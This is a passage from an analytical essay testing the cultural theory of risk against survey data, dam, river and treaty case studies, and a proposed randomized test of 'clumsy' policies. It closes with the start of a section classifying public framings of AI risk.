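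Saklani gives several reasons for the change. China had become a rival source of money for Nepal's infrastructure, and many of the people she interviewed believed that India had offered generous terms to keep its influence. India is also the only realistic buyer for Nepal's surplus power, so an Indian owner solves the problem of finding a buyer, which had weakened the first project. The terms are also better. Nepal will receive 21.9% of the electricity free, as well as royalties, and directly affected households will get 30 units of free electricity a month. Hydropower companies in Nepal also commonly sell shares to local people and pay for roads, schools and training, which one developer said costs less than a conflict with them.

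Thompson and Verweij expect people whose voice a policy excludes to force their way back in. If this explains why supporters of large dams returned after their defeat in 1995, then the policy of 1996 to 2002 excluded them and was not clumsy. But the government's work on Kali Gandaki A suggests that the policy included them. Their return would then need another explanation, such as the rivalry between India and China that Saklani describes.

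One could also call the new Arun-3 the clumsier of the two projects. The state gets royalties, a company gets a market, and local people get shares and free power, some of which they would not have received without the protests of the 1990s. Several of the former activists told Saklani that the risks to Nepal were now much lower. But the benefits mostly compensate people for the dam and do not give them a say in whether to build it. The new project answers the objection that Arun-3 was too expensive for Nepal, since an Indian company now pays for the construction, but it does less for those who believed that Nepal's rivers should supply Nepalis first, since Nepal receives only 21.9% of the electricity.

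## Surveys: do the four worldviews exist and predict opinions?

In the climate and water cases, cultural theorists decided for themselves which way of life each group represented. Surveys provide a more independent check, because researchers can ask thousands of people the same questions and see whether the answers form the predicted pattern. At least 73 survey studies since 1990 have measured the theory's worldviews or a close variant. The four worldviews appear at least roughly in people's answers, but most people agree with more than one, and a person's worldview poorly predicts which risks that person fears.

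### Dake's scales

Karl Dake, whose doctoral adviser was Wildavsky, turned the ways of life into questionnaire scales in 1990. The Yale law professor Dan Kahan explains in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* that Dake used two opinion surveys from San Francisco and Oakland that were designed for other purposes. He chose statements that seemed to express hierarchy, egalitarianism or individualism, and added a scale for fatalism two years later. People say how strongly they agree with each statement, and the researcher combines each person's answers into a separate score for each worldview.

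| Worldview | One of Dake's statements | Risks that should worry its adherents most |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | "I think I am stricter about right and wrong than most people." | Crime, terrorism and other threats to social order |
| Egalitarianism | "I support intensified federal efforts to eliminate poverty." | Nuclear power, pollution and other dangers from industry |
| Individualism | "In this country, the most able rise to the top." | Economic trouble and limits on the market |
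| Fatalism | "Cooperating with others rarely works." | No clear prediction |

Dake compared the scores with people's concern about 36 problems, from crime to the national debt. *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks* (Marris, Langford and O'Riordan, 1996) reports that his results broadly followed the theory's predictions, although the correlations were not very high. *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 1998) objects that Dake published only the statistically significant correlations, which makes the overall relationship look stronger than it was.

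Another problem is that the egalitarian scale overlaps with the list of 36 concerns. Three of its eight statements are that racial injustice, American interference abroad and the misuse of expert knowledge are very serious problems, and all three issues are also on the list. People who worry about racial injustice will therefore tend to score as egalitarians, and some of the match between worldviews and concerns may come from asking the same question twice.

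### How much the worldviews explain

Later researchers mostly judged the scales by how much of the variance in people's answers they explained. Suppose four people rate the danger of nuclear power at 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10. The average is 5, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from it, is also 5 ((9 + 1 + 1 + 9) ÷ 4). If the people who answered 4 and 8 are egalitarians and the other two are individualists, the egalitarians average 6 and the individualists average 4. Everyone is 2 points from their own group's average, so the remaining variance is 4. Worldview has explained one fifth of the variance, or 20%. "Explained" means only that worldview and ratings are correlated, since a third factor could be responsible for both.

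The figures from real surveys are much lower. For *Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France* (1998), Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris translated 20 of Dake's statements, five for each worldview, and interviewed a representative sample of 1,022 people about 20 risks. The worldviews explained the most variance for terrorism, at 6.3%. They explained only 2.8% for nuclear power, which had been one of the theory's main examples, and an average of about 3% across all 20 risks. Age, gender, class and similar facts explained slightly more, up to 7.8%.

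Even 6.3% is not much use for prediction. If the answers follow a bell curve and a researcher uses the worldview scores to pick the half of the population expected to worry more about terrorism, about 58% of those people will worry more than the typical person, compared with 50% if the researcher picked at random.

However, the small effects were mostly in the predicted direction. Egalitarians worried more about industrial risks, and hierarchists about crime and terrorism. Fatalists tended to think that the organizations in charge of nuclear power were incompetent. For 16 of the 20 risks, the worldviews added some predictive power beyond people's background. The individualism scale was the main failure, with almost no relation to any risk.

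Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, put the average at about 5% across the later surveys, most of them European. Other estimates go up to 10%. Defenders of the theory blame the scales. Researchers usually measure a scale's reliability, or how consistently people answer its statements, from 0 to 1, and want at least 0.7. The French scales reached only 0.44 to 0.60, and 22 of the studies that used the theory's own scales did not report reliability. An unreliable scale makes any real relationship look weaker than it is.

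Researchers can correct for this. Sjöberg's correction raised the figure from 5% to 7%. The simplest correction divides the explained variance by the scale's reliability. At the French scales' average reliability of about 0.54, this would raise 5% to about 9%. Correcting for errors in the risk ratings as well would raise it further, but better scales alone probably wouldn't make worldviews a major explanation of who fears what.

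A bad translation could also have weakened the European results. To check this, Sjöberg gave Dake's original American statements to 141 members of a church organization in Fresno, California. The sample was small, well educated and mostly female, but the correlations closely resembled Dake's. On average, the scales explained 9.3% of the variance in concern about Dake's 36 problems and 3.4% of the variance in ratings of 51 specific risks. The concerns they explained best included poverty, racial injustice and civil liberties, which have little to do with technology.

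Sjöberg concluded that cultural theory "simply is wrong". The alternative predictors he tested did much better, explaining 48% of the variance in risk ratings, but the most important one was how highly a person rated all the other risks. People who worry about most things unsurprisingly worry about nuclear power too, but this doesn't explain why they worry. Marris and colleagues make a similar point about the leading psychological approach, which predicts how risky people think something is partly from how much they dread it. It explained up to 50% of the variance in their survey, but dread and perceived risk are nearly the same thing.

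Ratings of danger may also be the wrong thing to predict. A framing includes a view of who is to blame and what to do, and Brenot and colleagues note that the scales predict people's preferred policies, and whom they trust, better than they predict ratings of risk. In the survey by Marris and colleagues, the strongest correlation between a worldview and a statement about nature, industry or technology was 0.46, or 21% of the variance. The strongest correlation with any risk rating was 0.34, or about 11%. A statement about the evils of big corporations is not very different from the political statements in Dake's scales, so the higher figure is less impressive than it looks. Still, cultural theory explains political disagreement about risk better than it explains fear.

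### Four worldviews, or left and right?

The same people often support both hierarchy and individualism, although the theory makes them opposites on both grid and group. The two scales correlated at 0.49 in France, and in Fresno they were related to Dake's 36 concerns in almost exactly the same way. The egalitarian scale showed nearly the reverse pattern. Allowing for that reversal, all three gave nearly the same pattern as an ordinary scale of liberal and conservative opinions, so Sjöberg saw them as a variation on familiar political attitudes.

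Norwegian surveys give more favorable results. *Grid-Group Theory and Political Orientations* (Grendstad, 2000) analyzed three of them, with 1,414, 1,024 and 1,006 people. Where people placed themselves on the left-right scale was clearly related to egalitarianism and individualism, but it explained almost nothing about hierarchy or fatalism. Left-right placement also failed to predict any of the environmental attitudes in the study, whereas egalitarianism predicted general concern for the environment, consistent with the theory. Fatalists distrusted every institution in the survey, from the courts to the mass media. The four worldviews are therefore not just another name for left and right, at least in Norway.

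But many of Grendstad's other predictions failed. Egalitarians did not consistently see technology as harmful. Hierarchists and individualists did not oppose animal rights, although Grendstad had expected them to. Worldviews had no detectable relation to whether people thought human nature was good or evil, although the theory gives each way of life its own view of human nature. For technology and human nature, the worldviews added hardly anything to what people's background and politics already explained. These surveys measured each worldview with only two or three statements, with reliabilities of 0.38 to 0.61, so poor measurement may explain some of the failures.

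More recent work supports the basic division into four. *Cultural theory and cultural cognition theory survey measures* (Johnson, Swedlow and Mayorga, 2020) applied factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer alike, to data from a national American panel. The theory's statements formed roughly the four expected groups. The resulting scores predicted people's views of risk only modestly, though somewhat better among people who knew a lot about politics. *Cultural worldviews and climate change* (Xue, Hine and colleagues) also found that four dimensions best fitted the answers of 515 Beijing residents to a combined set of Dake's and Kahan's statements.

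These results show that the four worldviews can be distinguished, but they cannot show that there are only four. The researchers wrote or chose statements on four themes, and the statements then fell into four groups. A questionnaire would be unlikely to reveal a fifth worldview, perhaps one centered on religious duty or family loyalty, if it had no statements about it. A better test would start from open questions and have people who didn't know the theory sort the answers.

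The statements also don't express the theory very well. Swedlow, Ripberger and colleagues (2020), in *Construct Validity of Cultural Theory Survey Measures*, found that three sets of survey measures generally lacked face validity (looking like a measure of the right thing) and content validity (covering the whole concept). For example, four of the eight statements in Dake's hierarchy scale are about the armed forces, patriotism or police powers, and none is about whether experts should set limits or whether people should keep to their assigned roles. A civil servant who believes in careful regulation, the theory's typical hierarchist, might get a low score. Swedlow and colleagues still found that the measures predicted attitudes reasonably well, and they think researchers can keep using them for that purpose. But this is weak support for the theory, because the measures may predict attitudes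 by capturing something other than grid and group.

### Most people are mixtures

Marris and colleagues also tried to sort their respondents, residents of the English city of Norwich, into types. If people had only one worldview each, they should score high on one scale and low on the other three. Only 18 of 129 people (14%) scored above the midpoint on just one scale. Of those 18, 14 were egalitarians, three were hierarchists, one was an individualist and none were fatalists. Nearly everyone else agreed with two or more worldviews.

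The questionnaire may account for some of this mixing. Many of the statements are easy to agree with, and a person can believe without contradiction that young people need more discipline and that rich people should pay more tax. Marris and colleagues also tried looser rules. One assigned people to a worldview if it was the only one on which they scored above the sample average, which raised the share with a single worldview to 32%. A still looser rule raised it to 46%.

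Johnson and Swedlow (2024), in *Measuring cultural identities in cultural theory survey research*, found much the same among 697 Americans. They compared several ways of classifying people, such as counting everyone above the average score or only people who agreed with every statement on a scale. The size of each group depended on the method, but they could never assign more than a minority of people unequivocally to one worldview. They could classify a majority only by allowing people to support more than one worldview.

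This is consistent with the theory, since Verweij and others have always said that one person can follow several ways of life. But an official who wants to hear every voice cannot simply invite one hierarchist, one egalitarian and one individualist from the general public, because few such people exist.

### Cultural cognition

Kahan and his collaborators measure the same idea in a rival way, which they call cultural cognition. Kahan regards mixed scores as a fault in Dake's method. The theory predicts that egalitarians will take environmental dangers seriously and that hierarchists will dismiss them, so it makes no clear prediction about someone who scores high on both the egalitarian and hierarchist scales. Kahan therefore replaced the four scales with two, one for each of the theory's dimensions, which give each person a single position on a two-axis map. The first scale runs from hierarchy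 to egalitarianism, with statements such as "The women's rights movement has gone too far." The second runs from individualism to communitarianism, or support for collective responsibility.

The full versions of both scales, with 13 and 17 statements, have reliabilities above 0.7 in American samples. The six-statement versions have reliabilities of 0.76 and 0.84. Part of the full versions' advantage comes from their length, and scales of similar length are about equally reliable in the two traditions.

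Giving each person a single position on the map also rules out mixed scores by design, so their absence doesn't show that people don't have mixed views. Someone who strongly favors both firm authority and greater equality ends up near the middle, next to someone who has no strong opinion on either. Johnson and colleagues found that Kahan's statements fell along his two dimensions, but the fit was poor. *Comparing cultural theory and cultural cognition theory survey measures to each other*, by Johnson and Swedlow, was the first study to compare the two kinds of measure on the same people. Both predicted moderately well how Americans judged ten hazards. After the researchers accounted for people's backgrounds, the four-worldview scales explained more of the variance than Kahan's did. Short paragraphs describing each worldview distinguished hierarchists from individualists better than single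 statements did.

Cultural cognition also drops fatalism. Kahan puts "hierarchical individualists" in the high-grid, low-group corner where cultural theorists put fatalists. An example is a rancher who resents the government but rules over his own family and workers. He has plenty of control over his life and worries about some risks but not others. Kahan says he has never understood why this corner should produce fatalism, and points out that Dake's original work left fatalism out too. If Kahan is right, fatalism is either in the wrong corner or not a way of life at all. Grendstad's finding that fatalists distrust every institution suggests that fatalism is a real attitude, but it could come from depression or bad luck rather than from grid and group.

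Kahan doesn't expect the American statements to work everywhere. A complaint about welfare cheats may not mean the same thing to a Swede as to an American, so researchers in each country need to write their own statements. Lord (2018), in *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions*, wrote a set for Britain and tested it on 1,533 people, whose worldviews predicted their views of risk broadly as expected. Writing new statements for each country is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a researcher who finds no relationship can always blame the statements.

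### The reply that worldviews belong to settings

Rayner and Thompson offered a more radical defense, arguing that worldviews belong to social settings rather than to the individuals surveyed. On this view, people adopt a setting's worldview while they have a role there. In Rayner's words, people "flit like butterflies from context to context", changing their arguments as they go. A manager might defend the chain of command at work, haggle like an individualist when selling a car, and insist on an equal say for everyone at a meeting of school parents. Marris and colleagues call this the "mobility" version of the theory. They contrast it with a "stability" version, associated with Douglas, in which people seek out the same kind of organization in every part of their lives.

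The mobility version can explain both the weak correlations and the mixed scores, because a questionnaire that people answer at home, about society in general, would reach them outside the settings that matter. But researchers would get the same weak results if the theory were false, so this explanation gives no reason to believe the theory. Defenders who use it also can't cite the surveys that supported the theory, such as those linking egalitarianism to concern about the environment.

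To test this version, researchers have to measure the settings. Marris and colleagues say a full test of the theory must show that the four worldviews exist, that the four kinds of social relations exist, and that each worldview goes with the kind of social relations the theory predicts. Most surveys cover only the first. Marris and colleagues began testing the other two by questioning 70 people from three organizations in Norwich. They expected radical environmentalists from a network called the Greenhouse to be egalitarian, adult Scout volunteers to be hierarchical, and people starting businesses with help from the Chamber of Commerce to be individualist.

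The Greenhouse fitted very well: 85% of its members counted as egalitarians under the loosest of the three rules. The Scouts leaned towards hierarchy, but only 22% counted as hierarchists. The new business owners had no common worldview. Marris and colleagues explained afterwards that many of them had started a business only because they had lost a job or couldn't find one. That may be true, but if researchers can discard any setting whose results contradict the theory, no setting can count against it. The Greenhouse result has a different weakness. People who already hold egalitarian views are more likely to join a group of radical environmentalists, so the result fits the stability version at least as well as the mobility version.

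Kahan proposed an experiment that could separate the two. Researchers would first measure the worldview of various settings, such as a university, a trading floor and a nuclear power plant. They would then move people between these settings at random and see whether their views on climate change or gun ownership changed as the theory predicts. Random assignment would stop people from choosing settings that suit them. Kahan knew of nobody who had tried the experiment, and doubted it would support the mobility version.

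Researchers could test the mobility version at a university that assigns students to housing by lottery, as some do, or at a large company that reorganizes some departments a year before others. If the new arrangements clearly changed how far rules and membership constrained people, but those people kept making the same arguments, that would count against the mobility version. So would finding that the same people gave nearly the same answers at work, at home and at their clubs. In each case the researchers would have to classify the settings before hearing the arguments.

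Some evidence already supports that. Kahan observes that people who doubt climate change and people who worry about it have fairly stable beliefs, which don't appear to change when they leave the office. In an experiment with 594 people, Lord tried to shift worldviews by reminding some participants of death and exposing them to egalitarian ideas. Neither their worldviews nor their views of risk changed. This is only weak evidence against the mobility version, because reading a text is not the same as living under different rules. And because the worldviews didn't change, the experiment could not show whether they influence views of risk.

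If the mobility version is right and people take their worldview from the setting, a campaigner who joins an official committee with a fixed agenda and a strict order of speaking should start to argue like a hierarchist. Policymakers seeking a clumsy solution could not get an egalitarian view by inviting egalitarians to a hierarchical meeting. They would have to maintain separate organizations that respond to each other from outside such meetings, as the environmental groups on the Rhine did for most of the cleanup.

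### Which of the four claims the surveys damage

Weak survey results most undermine the claim that there are only a few framings. The surveys support the modest claim that four themes recur in people's political opinions in several countries, but not the stronger claim that these are the only themes and that each person holds only one of them at a given moment. Kahan knew of no empirical test of the idea that only four or five ways of life are possible. Few people fit a single type, and the results for individualism and fatalism are much less consistent than those for egalitarianism. Public debates may still contain only a few framings even though private opinions are mixed, because parties and campaign groups simplify issues and attract people with unusually consistent views. The Greenhouse is an example. Researchers would have to study the debates themselves to find out.

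The survey results also indirectly weaken, somewhat, the claim that each framing covers only part of the problem. Douglas and Wildavsky argue that each way of life makes its adherents notice some dangers and overlook others. If worldviews explain only about 5% of the differences in what people fear, egalitarians and individualists must worry about much the same things, and their blind spots can't be very large. Organizations may still have blind spots for more ordinary reasons. The water companies downstream on the Rhine paid attention to pollution because they had to make the river fit to drink, whatever their worldview.

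Surveys of individual opinions can't test the other two claims, that policies fail when they leave a framing out and work better when they combine them all, because those claims are about policy outcomes. A policy may well fail because its makers ignored their critics, even if the critics don't belong to any of the four types. But without a reliable list of types, policymakers can't tell in advance whose views are missing. They would have to find out what people disagree about for each problem.

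## Can the case studies test the theory?

Evidence on whether clumsy policies succeed more often than elegant ones has to come from case studies. By 2015, Ney and Verweij thought this evidence increasingly supported clumsy solutions. But most of the cases share methodological weaknesses that would produce favorable results even if clumsiness made no difference.

### How favorable cases accumulate

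Researchers usually choose a case after they know how it ended. Verweij studied the Rhine because its recovery was surprising, and the opponents of Arun-3 wrote about the dam after they had stopped it. Kyoto is the main exception, since Verweij predicted its failure in 2001.

Choosing only clumsy successes and elegant failures as cases can create a pattern where none exists. Suppose there are 100 clumsy policies and 100 elegant ones, and 30 of each succeed, so clumsiness has no effect. Choosing cases this way could still produce 30 clumsy successes and 70 elegant failures, all of which fit the theory. This can happen without dishonesty, because a book about why elegant policies fail will naturally discuss the failures and may never mention the 30 that succeeded.

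The theory's supporters also decide which voices a policy included. Thompson and Verweij believe people can find the four ways of life "almost anywhere", and their examples include seat-belt laws, household budgets and the way hospitals handle nuclear waste. If they are right, a researcher can find every voice in a policy that succeeded, then apply a stricter test to one that failed and conclude that one voice was never really heard. Almost any policy that lasts contains some rules, some buying and selling, and some protest. Most cities license their taxis, let drivers compete for passengers and put up with an occasional strike, but it would be odd to count every taxi service as evidence for clumsiness.

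Successful policies also have more time to attract participants. The Rhine commission, for example, began talking to environmental groups only after most of the cleanup. A researcher who looked at it in 2000 might have thought these talks helped cause the cleanup's success, when they were a result of it.

Another problem is that cultural theorists partly define success as acceptance by all sides. Thompson and Verweij write that Britain's former agriculture ministry and most national aid agencies were not clumsy enough and therefore eroded democracy. That may be a good moral objection, but if researchers also use it to measure success, clumsy policies will do better by definition. A vaccination campaign that ended a disease would lose points if a minority objected, and a committee would gain some for satisfying everyone even if it vaccinated nobody.

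Some sympathetic scholars have doubts about testing the theory. Tansey and O'Riordan (1999), in *Cultural theory and risk*, complain that the emphasis on "testing" drew too much attention to the grid-group typology and led people to misinterpret it. They value the theory more for helping us understand why some dangers become political, and for its advice to consider how people make decisions as well as how large a risk is. This is a good defense of the theory as a guide to interpretation, but it doesn't support the claim that clumsy policies produce better results.

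### Clumsy failures and elegant successes

The table sorts the climate and water cases, giving the theory the benefit of the doubt wherever the classification is open to dispute.

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | The Rhine cleanup; Nepal's smaller power stations; cheap solar power | Nearly empty: perhaps the Great Lakes, where many groups had a hearing but cuts were smaller |
| Elegant | Nearly empty: French nuclear power | The Kyoto Protocol; the first Arun-3; the Finnish plan to privatize a forest in Nepal |

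Clumsy failures are probably more common than the table suggests. Many committees bring every interest together and produce nothing, and few people write books about them. Other failures go uncounted because analysts blame the deadlock on poor communication and no longer classify the policy as clumsy.

The wording of the theory may have made these gaps easier to overlook. Thompson and Verweij wrote in 2004 that successful solutions to social ills consist of combinations of the ways of life. Two years later, Verweij and colleagues wrote that successful solutions "tend to" consist of such combinations, which allows for exceptions. Both statements are about successes, so researchers could support them without looking at a failure. But a policymaker needs to know how often clumsy policies succeed. If failed policies were clumsy just as often as successful ones, the pattern among successes would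 not show that clumsiness helps.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 may be another elegant success. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The treaty set binding limits on CFCs and on halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. *Setting the stage for climate action under the Montreal Protocol* (Andersen, Gonzalez and Sherman, Eos, 2022) reports that every member of the United Nations joined, and that countries phased out more than 99% of the production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals.

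This record is awkward for Thompson and Verweij, who have a low opinion of costly global treaties. They could reply that the Montreal Protocol turned out to be cheap, but the treaty itself may have helped to make it cheap. According to *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), the chemical company DuPont argued for years that replacing CFCs was technically impossible, but announced shortly after the signing that it had workable substitutes. If so, a binding treaty lowered the cost as well as sharing it out, whereas Thompson and Verweij thought that competition had to lower it.

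On one reading, the protocol was elegant. It rested on scientists' single definition of the problem, that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. Governments adopted a single remedy, compulsory limits with deadlines, and applied it to companies that had said it could not work. This is very close to the hierarchists' ideal. People could keep their refrigerators, so nobody had to adopt the simpler life that egalitarians would have wanted. Legal Planet's *climate change ozone depletion and the new york times* (2019) notes that the treaty's targets and timetables became a model for Kyoto, which cultural theorists consider a typical elegant failure.

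But someone could also call it clumsy. Before there was a treaty, consumers boycotted spray cans and some foam packaging, and governments then banned certain products. Companies competed to sell substitutes. Poorer countries got more time to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay for it. Governments also kept revising the treaty, an approach Andersen and colleagues call "start and strengthen". They count four amendments in the 1990s and six smaller adjustments by 2007. The adjustments needed only the members' consensus, not a new round of ratification, so governments could respond quickly to new evidence. The people who took part were varied too. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) describes the issue's contributors as scientists, diplomats, regulators, activists and scholars who were closely involved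 in protecting the ozone layer and the climate.

Each reading of the Montreal Protocol is plausible, but an analyst has to apply the same rule to Kyoto. Under a lenient rule, which counts any trace of a framing, Montreal is a clumsy success and Kyoto, with its targets, tradable permits and exemption for poor countries, is a clumsy failure. Under a strict rule, which requires the supporters of each framing to shape the policy, Montreal is an elegant success and Kyoto an elegant failure. Either rule gives both treaties the same label, though one succeeded and the other failed, so the pair shows no connection between clumsiness and success. The two treaties support the theory only if the analyst is lenient with Montreal and strict with Kyoto.

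A rule between these two might separate the treaties fairly. For instance, an analyst could call a treaty clumsy if governments change it within ten years in response to critics. But the analyst would have to choose the rule without knowing which treaty succeeded, and these two are so famous that any analyst would already know.

Countries may also have joined for a simpler reason, which is to protect their trade. According to *Lessons from Ozone*, by the early 1990s the treaty covered so much of the world economy that staying out had become expensive. A country facing that loss has a selfish reason to join, even if nobody has listened to its critics.

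The treaty's main side effect supports the claim that each framing captures only part of a problem. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but can trap thousands of times more heat than carbon dioxide. Governments did not agree to reduce HFCs until 2016, in an amendment signed in Kigali, Rwanda. An elegant focus on ozone could explain the delay. But the scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan had warned in 1975 that CFCs and related chemicals were powerful greenhouse gases, so the information came from the same scientific community that supplied the official framing. The treaty also helped the climate a great deal by getting rid of CFCs, and Andersen and colleagues cite a 2007 finding that it had reduced warming more than any other treaty, including Kyoto.

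### Was ozone a tame problem?

Cultural theorists can also reply, as Prins and Rayner did, that ozone depletion was a tame problem. They can add that it therefore needed only an elegant solution. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, uses the same distinction between tame and wicked problems to explain why governments acted quickly on ozone but have failed to control global warming.

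The two problems looked more alike before 1987 than they do now. Both involve gases that stay in the air for decades and spread around the world, which encourages free riding and makes delay harmful. Many economists then doubted that countries could solve such a problem together, and the largest producer of CFCs insisted that there was no alternative to them. Someone classifying the ozone problem in 1985 might well have called it wicked. If analysts call a problem tame only after somebody has solved it, no successful elegant solution can count against the theory.

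Still, some of the differences were visible in advance. A fairly small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, whereas almost everybody burns fossil fuels. An analyst could therefore have classified ozone as tame in 1985 by counting producers. But cultural theorists have not committed to such a rule.

Critics have found the wicked-problem concept too loose for reasons unrelated to ozone. Pesch and Vermaas (2020) report more than 15,000 citations of Rittel and Webber's article, up from 10,000 three years earlier. Peters (2017), in *What is so wicked about wicked problems?*, calls the concept a fad and argues that many problems described as wicked would not meet a strict definition. Termeer, Dewulf and Biesbroek (2019) similarly complained that scholars had stretched the term to cover too much. The theory recommends clumsy solutions for wicked problems, so if almost any hard problem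 counts as wicked, it recommends them for many problems that an ordinary law or invention could solve.

Turnbull and Hoppe, in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, go further and place the wickedness in politics. They call a problem wicked when the people inquiring into it remain so far apart in their ideas, interests and institutions that they cannot reach even partial answers. Practitioners deal with this by breaking the problem into smaller questions, settling some provisionally and reopening others. If Turnbull and Hoppe are right, calling ozone tame partly means that governments managed to agree about it, which doesn't explain why they agreed. Their account also suggests a more modest remedy, in which opponents adjust to one another on one small question at a time and nobody has to check whether all four ways of life are present.

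### Designing clumsy solutions on purpose

Researchers could avoid many of these difficulties by setting out to create a clumsy solution and then watching what happens. Ney and Verweij took a step in this direction by using cultural theory to assess 17 widely used decision-making procedures. They judged six most likely to start the kind of dialogue that produces clumsy solutions, and seven least likely. They also suggested how organizers could extend the other four, which almost met the criteria.

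Ney and Verweij ranked the procedures by comparing them with what the theory requires, so the ranking is a prediction. It can't show whether the six favored procedures lead to cleaner rivers or safer towns. But it is useful because other researchers can now test it without deciding for themselves which procedures ought to work.

A procedure may also include every voice without leading to any action. *Crossing the wicked frontier* (Hewitt, 2024) describes Hernández-Jiménez and Winder's 2009 study of planning around Madrid. They found that powerful groups encouraged noisy debate while avoiding their environmental obligations, a strategy they called "paralysis by analysis". Thompson and Verweij expect constructive argument to be noisy too, so an observer at the meetings might not be able to distinguish it from this strategy.

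One of the clearest attempts to design a clumsy solution took place in Nocera Inferiore, a town in southern Italy at the foot of Monte Albino. A landslide killed people there in 2005. Officials proposed new structural defenses, and the money available grew from €2.7 million to €7.2 million, but the town council rejected conventional engineering works, with the support of many residents. Scolobig, Thompson and Linnerooth-Bayer (2016), in *Compromise not consensus*, describe what a European research project did next, in 2010 and 2011:

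1. The researchers reviewed earlier studies and press reports, interviewed important local people and surveyed residents about how to manage the risk.
2. They used the theory to sort the answers into a few rival perspectives, each with its own definition of the problem and its own solution.
3. Experts drew up a package of technical measures to match each perspective, and each package had to fit within a fixed budget.
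4. A group of selected residents discussed the packages in a series of meetings, alongside other activities that were open to the public.
5. The group negotiated a compromise. Its members could support it for different reasons, and did not have to agree on what the problem was.

The third step is the most original. Public meetings often give residents one official plan to accept or reject. In Nocera Inferiore, people who disagreed with the official view had their own plan, with technical details from experts, so they could bargain over particular measures. Participants kept their basic beliefs and still reached a joint recommendation. However, according to weADAPT's *Co-designed nature-based solution in Nocera Inferiore, Italy*, residents and the victims' committee fiercely opposed relocation, which remains a source of conflict.

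Construction began in 2018, seven years after the compromise. Builders repaired the slope and reinforced three channels with stone and vegetation to reduce erosion. The work cost €637,000, less than a tenth of the sum once set aside for defenses. weADAPT attributes the delay partly to slow transfer of funds and has no information on how well the works perform. It reports no attempt to copy the solution elsewhere.

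The project is good evidence that people with incompatible views of a risk can agree on what to do, even in a town that had already rejected the official proposals. It is weaker evidence that clumsy solutions work better, because there was no similar town with an ordinary consultation to compare it with. According to weADAPT, a shortage of money was also one of the main reasons for choosing natural materials over concrete. The project can't confirm that only a few framings exist, because the researchers used the theory to sort people's answers. The researchers included Michael Thompson, one of the theory's founders.

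Even good records of later landslides would take a long time to settle the matter. Suppose a dangerous landslide has a 2% chance each year, and the works cut this to 1%. The chance of ten years without one would rise only from about 82% to about 90%, so a decade without a dangerous landslide would be weak evidence that the works had reduced the risk.

A comparison of two places is more informative, even if neither used cultural theory. *Public Participation and Trade-offs in Flood Risk Mitigation* (Scolobig, Pellizzoni and Bianchizza, 2016) compares flood protection in two Italian Alpine communities. One of them, Vipiteno-Sterzing, involved citizens through a structured process. The paper leaves open whether formal participation guarantees good results. Cultural theorists need the same caution, since the fourth claim requires participation to improve the result as well as the discussion.

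### A test that could refute the fourth claim

To test whether combining framings works better, researchers would have to start with policies whose results nobody yet knows. Local plans for floods and landslides would be suitable, because many towns write them and engineers can estimate how many people remain in danger. Researchers could recruit towns that were about to write a plan and randomly assign half to one of Ney and Verweij's six favored procedures. In the other towns, the technical office would write the plan as usual. Random assignment matters because a town that listens to everybody may also be richer or better run, and so more likely to succeed anyway.

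Coders would then have to check whether the favored procedures had produced clumsier plans. They would read the plans and debate records with the towns' names removed and without knowing what happened later. They would also need a written rule for when a framing counts as included. For example, the rule might require that the plan contain a measure the framing's supporters asked for and that the records show another group changing its position in response.

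At least two people should code every plan separately, and the researchers should report how much more often the coders agree than they would by chance. If each coder calls 90% of the plans clumsy, they will agree 82% of the time even if they decide at random (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). An agreement rate of 85% would then be little better than chance and would suggest that the rule was too lenient.

The measure of success must not include satisfaction or agreement. The researchers could define success in advance as halving the number of people in danger within five years and within the budget. Engineers who did not know how a town had made its decision would count them. The researchers could still survey residents, but they should report those results separately.

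The study would have to be fairly large. If half of ordinary plans succeed and 70% of clumsy plans do, researchers need about 93 towns in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If a study of that size found no difference, researchers could rule out an advantage of more than about 14 percentage points, which would refute any claim of a large improvement. Recruiting 186 towns would be difficult but perhaps not impossible, since some public bodies already use the idea. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, uses clumsy solutions to structure some of its public participation.

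Another 93 towns could adopt a portfolio, with departments and local groups working separately. If these towns did as well as the clumsy ones, variety would be enough without the dialogue.

Researchers could also run an easier version using historical cases. They could list every environmental treaty signed between 1970 and 2000 and give coders only documents written before each signing. Coders would recognize the Montreal Protocol and Kyoto, but probably not most of the others. This version would lack random assignment, so it could not show that clumsiness caused any success. It would at least fill in the table with cases that nobody had selected for their outcomes.

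Cultural theorists believe that the same four ways of life recur at every scale. If they object that a town's landslide plan is too small to be much evidence about global problems, they would have to explain why clumsiness should help at some scales and not at others.

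## How people frame AI risk

The claim that people use only a few framings is the easiest of the four to check, because researchers have surveyed more than 20,000 people about AI since 2021. They have found between two and five framings, depending on whom they studied and how. Activists' writing fairly closely resembles the ways of life the theory describes. Experts and the general public differ mainly in how dangerous and how controllable they expect AI to be, and those expectations seem to have little to do with their views on how to organize society.

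### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev used one text to represent each of their three groups. For people who fear a catastrophe, they chose *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superhuman AI. For accelerationists, they chose *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The text for critical scholars is the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a nonprofit that works with marginalized communities.

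Andreessen's manifesto is close to pure individualism. He trusts markets to look after people, treats "builders" as heroes and regulators as an obstacle, and believes more technology can solve any material problem. DAIR is nearly as close to egalitarianism. It wants affected communities to help design research and get paid for it, and it defends the right to refuse to build harmful technology.

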